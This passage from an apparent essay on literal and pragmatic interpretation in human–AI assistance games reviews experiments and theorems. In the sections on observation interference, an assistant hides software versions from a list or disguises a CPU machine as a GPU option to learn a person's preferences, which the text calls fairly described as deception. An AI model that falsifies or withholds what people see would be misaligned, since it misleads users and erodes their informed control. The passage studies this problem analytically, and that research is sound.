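The students therefore expected a receiver who shared their goal and would use it to interpret the word, which is close to the fully rational assumption. The experiment gives that assumption only limited support. In harder rounds, which also required reasoning about alternative words, the barrier made no significant difference to what students said (65% against 63%). The receiver was a program, which the experimenters had described as intelligent and keen to help, so the experiment did not test how a human receiver would interpret the word. Students had also played ten practice rounds in which they were told when a better choice had been available.

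### Language models and an unreliable speaker

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested language models as receivers that must infer what kind of speaker is instructing them. They compared the models with people who did much the same task in a separate study by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues. The receiver builds small structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions are complete, and others leave out a colour or a number. For example, "Stack three blue blocks, then stack two blocks to the left" does not give the colour of the second stack, but the natural inference is that it is also blue.

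One of the two speakers, Pragmatic Pia, leaves something out only when the natural inference is correct. The other, Literal Lisa, is reliable in everything she says, but the natural inference is wrong for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, and the builder sees the intended structure after every attempt. The ideal builder would follow both speakers' words but learn to fill in the gaps only for Pia.

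The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three date from 2025 and have since been replaced, so current models may do better. Bila and colleagues chose them partly because they gave lower confidence ratings to ambiguous instructions in a pilot, whereas two other models gave all instructions equal ratings.

None of the three models started as a literal receiver. With Pia, they made the natural inference in 98% (GPT), 92% (Claude) and 89% (Gemini) of incomplete instructions, without seeing any examples. Their reactions to Lisa differed more. On a four-point scale, GPT's confidence in its handling of incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower. The difference was largest for people. When the speaker changed from Lisa to Pia, GPT's confidence recovered quickly, as most people's did, while Gemini's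 stayed reduced. All the builders stayed confident about complete instructions from either speaker, which suggests that they distinguished what Lisa said from what she left out.

In a second version, a builder could ask one question per instruction and always got a correct answer. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If the natural inference is right with probability *p*, relying on it earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which beats the 5 points from asking only if *p* is above 0.75. For Pia's incomplete instructions *p* is 1, and for Lisa's it is 1/3. The best policy is therefore to ask Lisa every time and Pia never. The last column of the table is a rough total for all 40 instructions, worked out from the average accuracy and the number of questions:

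| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Best policy with both speakers known | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT had been the most sensitive to the difference between the speakers when it only had to rate its confidence, but it almost never asked questions. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker. It was more accurate than GPT but scored lower because its questions to Pia lost it points. A builder who made no mistakes but asked about every gap would have scored 280, so treating the two speakers alike by itself loses points. Both speakers left out the same amount of information, but they differed in whether the gaps could be filled. When Bila and colleagues asked the models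 to compare the speakers, the models answered that Lisa left out more.

The people in the separate study did adjust their questions to the speaker. Half of them asked at least one question, and these 40 people asked Lisa 297 questions, 35% more than the 220 they asked Pia. Claude asked Lisa 12% more questions than Pia, and Gemini asked her 2% more. The comparison is inexact because the people got no answers and lost no points for asking. Still, they asked Lisa more often even though they gained nothing by it, while the models mostly did not, despite having a good reason to.

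An assistant can supply what these models lacked by explicitly modelling the speaker's goal. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that assumes a person has a plan for both of them and has put part of it into words. If someone sets out three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", the assistant infers that three of each are needed. Across 55 problems in two simulated environments, it was more accurate and more helpful than both a language model that followed instructions literally and GPT-4V, an older model that had all the same information. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters, so the raters did not read instructions literally either, at least in cooperative tasks like these.

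### One kind of receiver or several

The experiments show that receivers are of more than one type. In Cai and Wang's game and in Wang and colleagues', people in the same room with the same instructions reasoned to different depths, and some fitted no type. Most people answered the random message picker literally, but a few still treated it as rational despite instructions to the contrary.

A person's type also varies with who is speaking and how hard the problem is. The same receivers trusted Pia's omissions and doubted Lisa's, and readers gave an adult's words more credit than a child's. Hsieh and Wang's senders reasoned further when the game had fewer states. A modeller who wants a realistic share of literal workers therefore has to specify who the workers think is speaking and how hard the problem is, because an estimate from one laboratory will not carry over to another setting.

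People went beyond the literal meaning with little trouble when the situation singled out one reading, as with the nearby circle or the colour of the last stack. When several codes were equally good, as with A and B, people started at chance and needed many rounds of feedback. The timing code in the valve example is like A and B, so this evidence suggests that a new worker who wasn't told about the code would probably take the foreman's instruction literally or guess.

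## Which communication strategies a theory should accept

Theorists who agree on how often people read literally and how much harm each misreading does could still disagree about which communication schemes a theory should accept. The choice affects the theory's conclusions, because what the best pair of agents must do depends on which pairs the theory counts. A theory that accepts every scheme may base its conclusion on a code nobody would use, while a very strict one may exclude things people do every day.

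### An assistant that can hide things

Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell had to make this choice in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In their assistance games, neither the human nor the AI assistant sees the whole state of the world, and the assistant's actions can change what the human sees.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action has the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but gives the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first, perhaps with some randomising, but could not produce the first from the second. For example, a photograph is more informative than a blurred copy of it.

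In the simplest example, the assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. It can turn on logging first, so that the human sees whether the installation succeeded. The human can then do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or run an experiment, for a payoff of 1 if the software is there and −2 if not. Without a log, the experiment has an expected payoff of ½ − 1 = −½, so she does nothing. With a log, she runs it only after a success, for an expected payoff of ½. Leaving the log off is an interfering action, and the best assistant turns it on. More generally, if the human can work out everything the assistant has observed, some optimal pair contains no interfering actions.

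This changes if the assistant knows something that the human does not. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a program for running calculations on graphics cards. There are ten versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. It can hide any combination of them from the list, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions, all of which interfere except hiding nothing. She gets 1 for choosing a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. If three versions are available and one of those is compatible, the full list gives her a one-in-three chance of choosing it. If the assistant hides every incompatible version, she sees only the compatible one and gets 1.

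Emmons and his co-authors prove that every optimal pair in this game includes interfering actions. The human can benefit from them without a code by installing a version from the list. The reverse scheme, in which the assistant hides the compatible versions, would leave her guessing which of the missing versions were available. The permutation argument fails here because the assistant can remove entries from the list but not add them.

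### Two conditions for plausible behaviour

*Taking Instructions Literally* treats human behaviour as more plausible if it meets two conditions, both based on the idea that people rarely use consequential actions as messages. The first is that the human takes observations at face value, like someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer and does not look for a message in the number.

Taking an instrument at face value here means learning from it only what it would indicate if nobody had interfered, which may be less than the display suggests. In another of the paper's examples, a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. An assistant with better information could replace the number with its estimate of the temperature. If the display then reads 12, a human who knows the assistant's rule learns that it is about 12 degrees, while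 one who takes the display at face value learns only that it is warm.

The second condition is that when the human's choice cannot affect the later state of the world, she takes the option with the highest immediate reward, even if another option would give the assistant useful information.

In the example for this condition, a human chooses between two computers. She prefers either machines with graphics processors (GPUs) or machines with only ordinary processors (CPUs), and among CPU machines she prefers either Intel or AMD. The assistant doesn't know these preferences. It watches her choose, and later chooses between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. The assistant's choice is worth 10 if it matches her preference and 0 if not, while her own choice is worth at most 1.

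If she is offered one machine of each type, her choice tells the assistant what it needs to know. If both are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. The assistant can then make one of them look like a GPU machine. The table gives the expected payoffs in this situation if all her preferences are equally likely and independent:

| Human | Assistant | Her choice | Assistant's choice | Total |
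|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks her favourite | Shows the real options | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Picks her favourite | Shows a false GPU option | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Picks the first machine to mean "GPU", the second to mean "CPU" | Shows the real options | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Picks her favourite and says which type she prefers | Shows the real options | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the second row, the false option works as a question. She loses 0.5 on average because she chooses without knowing the brands, but the assistant learns which type she prefers. If the later choice were worth L instead of 10, the question would be worth asking when 0.5 + L > 1 + L/2, that is, when L > 1.

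The third row shows that the pair can do equally well without interference, but only by using a code. Emmons and his co-authors find the code implausible because it requires an earlier agreement and makes the human ignore her preference between the machines on offer. The payoffs support this view, because if the human and the assistant each picked one of the two possible codes at random, they would average 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, which is less than they get with no signal.

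The last row requires a direct channel from the human to the assistant. "Taking Instructions Literally" proves that if both sides can send free messages, there is always an optimal pair in which the human meets both conditions and the assistant never interferes. The paper is cautious about applying this result because messages take time and people may not understand what an assistant tells them. Asking about every decision would also be a burden if there were many decisions.

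### How the results depend on the reader

Whether shortening the CUDA list withholds information from the human depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows only that some versions are missing, she learns less than she would from the full list. If she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer that the versions listed are compatible, which she could not have learned from the full list.

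*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* therefore gives a second definition of interference, which applies to the assistant's whole policy and measures how much a human who knows that policy can learn from a signal. By this definition, hiding the incompatible versions is not interference, and every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference. The proof replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one. The pair does no worse, because the human can always discard the extra information and act as she did before.

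This guarantee assumes that the human knows the assistant's policy and will adopt whatever strategy goes with it. In the example with two computers, the guarantee holds only because of the code in the third row. If the human instead chooses based on immediate reward, the assistant's best response interferes under both definitions.

Whether "interference" is the right word also depends on how the human interprets the label. The paper avoids "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, whatever the assistant hides. She would know that a GPU option might be false, and would still base her choice on it in case it was real. But a human who takes the label at face value forms a false belief about the machine in front of her, and "deception" seems a fair word for that.

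If people make random mistakes, the assistant has a further reason to interfere. Suppose a human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. A perfectly rational human gets 4 on average with either. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she gets 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because she makes more mistakes when she knows little is at stake. With β = 0.1, she gets 2.60 with the manual and only 2.39 with the summary. The best policy depends on how error-prone the human is, and at β = 1 the gain from showing only the summary is under 2%.

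### Five schemes

The positions in this dispute are easier to compare on particular schemes:

| Scheme | Full rationality with one utility | Literal receiver | Reasoning from a common language | No prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed words ("cat" for a dog) | Accepts, since it pays as well as plain words | Rejects, since it causes the wrong action | Usually rejects, since the reasoning stops at plain words | Rejects, since strangers cannot expect it |
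| Timing code | Accepts, since it pays more than plain speech | Rejects, since timing has no literal meaning | Rejects, since the reasoning never gives timing a meaning | Rejects, since swapping "early" and "late" works equally well |
| Code agreed beforehand | Accepts, since both sides know it | Accepts only if the agreement sets the literal reading | Accepts, since the agreement becomes the common language | Excludes it by assumption |
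| "Can you pass the salt?" | Accepts, as one of many ways to ask | Rejects, since the literal answer is "yes" | Accepts if the receiver considers why anyone would ask | Accepts for strangers who share English |
| Action that informs through its ordinary purpose | Accepts, since it costs little or nothing | Accepts if the receiver learns from behaviour | Accepts, since its purpose is clear without words | Accepts, since each side can work it out |

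The first row needs the word "usually" because two of the theories that use ordinary meaning, Farrell's test and a slight preference for honesty, do not rule out reversed words.

Codes agreed in advance deserve more attention than they get in theories about strangers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same game for T rounds while the human's preferences change, with only the human seeing the current preference. Both learn as they play, and their shortfall is how far their total reward falls below about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Without any agreement, the paper's algorithms keep this shortfall to roughly T^(3/4). With a shared codebook from the start that translates sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant, it falls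 to roughly √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The codebook helps because the human can announce a change of strategy, so the assistant does not have to discover it by trial and error. The announcements can be short. In the first valve game, the worker has 625 possible strategies and the foreman has four sentences, so sequences of five sentences would be enough to name every strategy (4⁵ = 1,024). A theory that excludes agreed codes would exclude the fastest method Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found, though they leave open whether agents without a codebook could learn as fast.

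What a literal theory predicts depends heavily on what the theorist includes in the reading λ. A receiver who takes "Can you pass the salt?" as a question about ability answers "yes" and does not pass it. But English speakers may have learned that "can you" introduces a request. If so, the request is part of λ, and even a literal receiver passes the salt.

A receiver could also infer the request. Suppose one diner in five wants the salt, and diners who want it ask this question 30% of the time, while other diners ask it 1% of the time. After hearing the question, the receiver should put the probability that the speaker wants the salt at 0.06/(0.06 + 0.008), or about 88%. The receiver needs no earlier agreement to infer this, because people who do not want salt have little reason to ask.

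The block-building robot of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac infers a person's goal in a similar way, by working out which goal would make their move worth choosing. They compare the resulting signal to a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. In their game, the behaviour of someone working alone makes one pairing of moves and goals stand out. However, a real person might not always notice the benefit of signalling. With a prior of 0.25 for the low shape, a human who wants the tall shape gains 0.56 by signalling if the imagined robot has β = 1, but only 0.04 if it has β = 10.

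The boundary between an informative action and a code can also be gradual. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) describes a person using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a notepad with a marker pen next to it. Pushing the joystick straight at the notepad is the ordinary action, but the robot may infer that the person wants the marker. Aiming at the far side of the notepad is clearer, and the robot could probably interpret it without being told. A convention could equally well assign "up" to the notepad and "down" to the marker, but nobody would guess it. Aiming at the far side exaggerates an ordinary action, while the up/down convention is a code, and many possible inputs lie between them.

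### What "reasonable" can mean

Theorists who call a scheme reasonable may mean at least four different things. They may mean that both sides could work it out separately (it is reachable), that it does little harm if the receiver takes it literally (it is safe), that the agents could find it in a realistic amount of time (it is computable), or that people actually use it.

Requiring a scheme to be **reachable** is right for a single meeting between strangers, but it is too strict for people who will work together for months, because a scheme they cannot reach on the first day may be easy to reach by the tenth. Jonnavittula and Losey had their robot teach its own convention while helping. Once it had guessed the person's goal, it moved the arm in the direction that would have signalled that goal most clearly, as long as the detour was small. In their user study, people spent less time controlling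 this robot than one that left them to discover the convention, and the demonstrations also worked better than written instructions.

Some reachable schemes are not **safe**. If valve 3 usually needs turning, two strangers can work out that silence should mean "turn valve 3". But a literal worker who hears nothing does nothing, so the payoff falls from about 0.9 to 0.

Safety also depends on which literal reader one assumes. Crescenzi (2022), in *Coordination through ambiguous language*, gives the example of a central banker who promises to keep interest rates constant if growth is "sustained". Two firms hear the same speech but may have different thresholds for "sustained", so the public statement acts like two private messages. The same could happen with the instruction "turn valve 1 if the pressure is high". Suppose the pressure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the foreman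 means above 60, and two workers follow his words literally. A worker who takes "high" to mean above 70 fails to turn the valve when he should in one case in ten, for an average loss of 0.1. One who takes it to mean above 50 turns the valve when he shouldn't in one case in ten, for an average loss of 0.2.

**Computable.** All five schemes in the table are easy to carry out, so this standard does not distinguish between them. It matters more for theories that require the best possible pair, which can be extremely hard to find. The 63% in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' result is rounded from 1 − 1/e. They prove that no fast algorithm can keep the shortfall small against a larger share of the optimum unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

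Fixing one side's behaviour makes the other side's problem much easier, which is a practical argument for modelling a simple human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) takes this approach, defining the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But being easy to compute does not make a communication scheme reasonable, since a scheme that uses reversed words takes no more computation than one that uses plain words.

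A theory could accept the strategies that are actually **used**. People often ask for salt indirectly and sometimes say the opposite of what they mean, so this standard accepts sarcasm, even though sarcasm fails the safety test. It also accepts habits that work only within a group. In the Cat and Dog game, for example, language models used light signals, although removing the barrier was the reachable and safe choice.

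For an assistant that has to serve unfamiliar people, I would put the safe standard first and the reachable standard second, then add agreed codes as the assistant and each person get to know each other.

### When a literal reader changes the strength of a result

The choice of standard also affects how much a theorem proves. A theorem about every optimal pair gets weaker if the theory accepts fewer pairs, because it then covers fewer cases. The CUDA result covers every optimal pair, including any that use codes, so it does not depend on a literal reader. The result about the two computers covers only humans who choose for immediate reward, and anyone who accepts the code in the third row can avoid its conclusion.

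Other theorems show that at least one optimal pair has a certain property, and these are stronger if the pair must also be plausible. The theorem about free messages in both directions is strong because it guarantees a pair in which the human behaves naturally. The theorem that interference is never necessary at the level of whole policies is weaker than it appears, because the human's part may be a code that nobody would use.

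The assumption can also distort the size of an effect. In the example with two computers, forbidding the assistant to interfere lowers the total from 10.5 to 6 if the human chooses for immediate reward and cannot speak. If she can say which type she prefers, the ban doesn't lower the total, because the best pair gets 11 without interference. A designer who took 4.5 as the value of interference would overstate it for most people who can type a sentence to their assistant. In the temperature display example, the assumption instead understates a benefit. If the modelled human takes every number literally, the assistant's better estimate adds no value, although a real user might need only one sentence of explanation to understand it.
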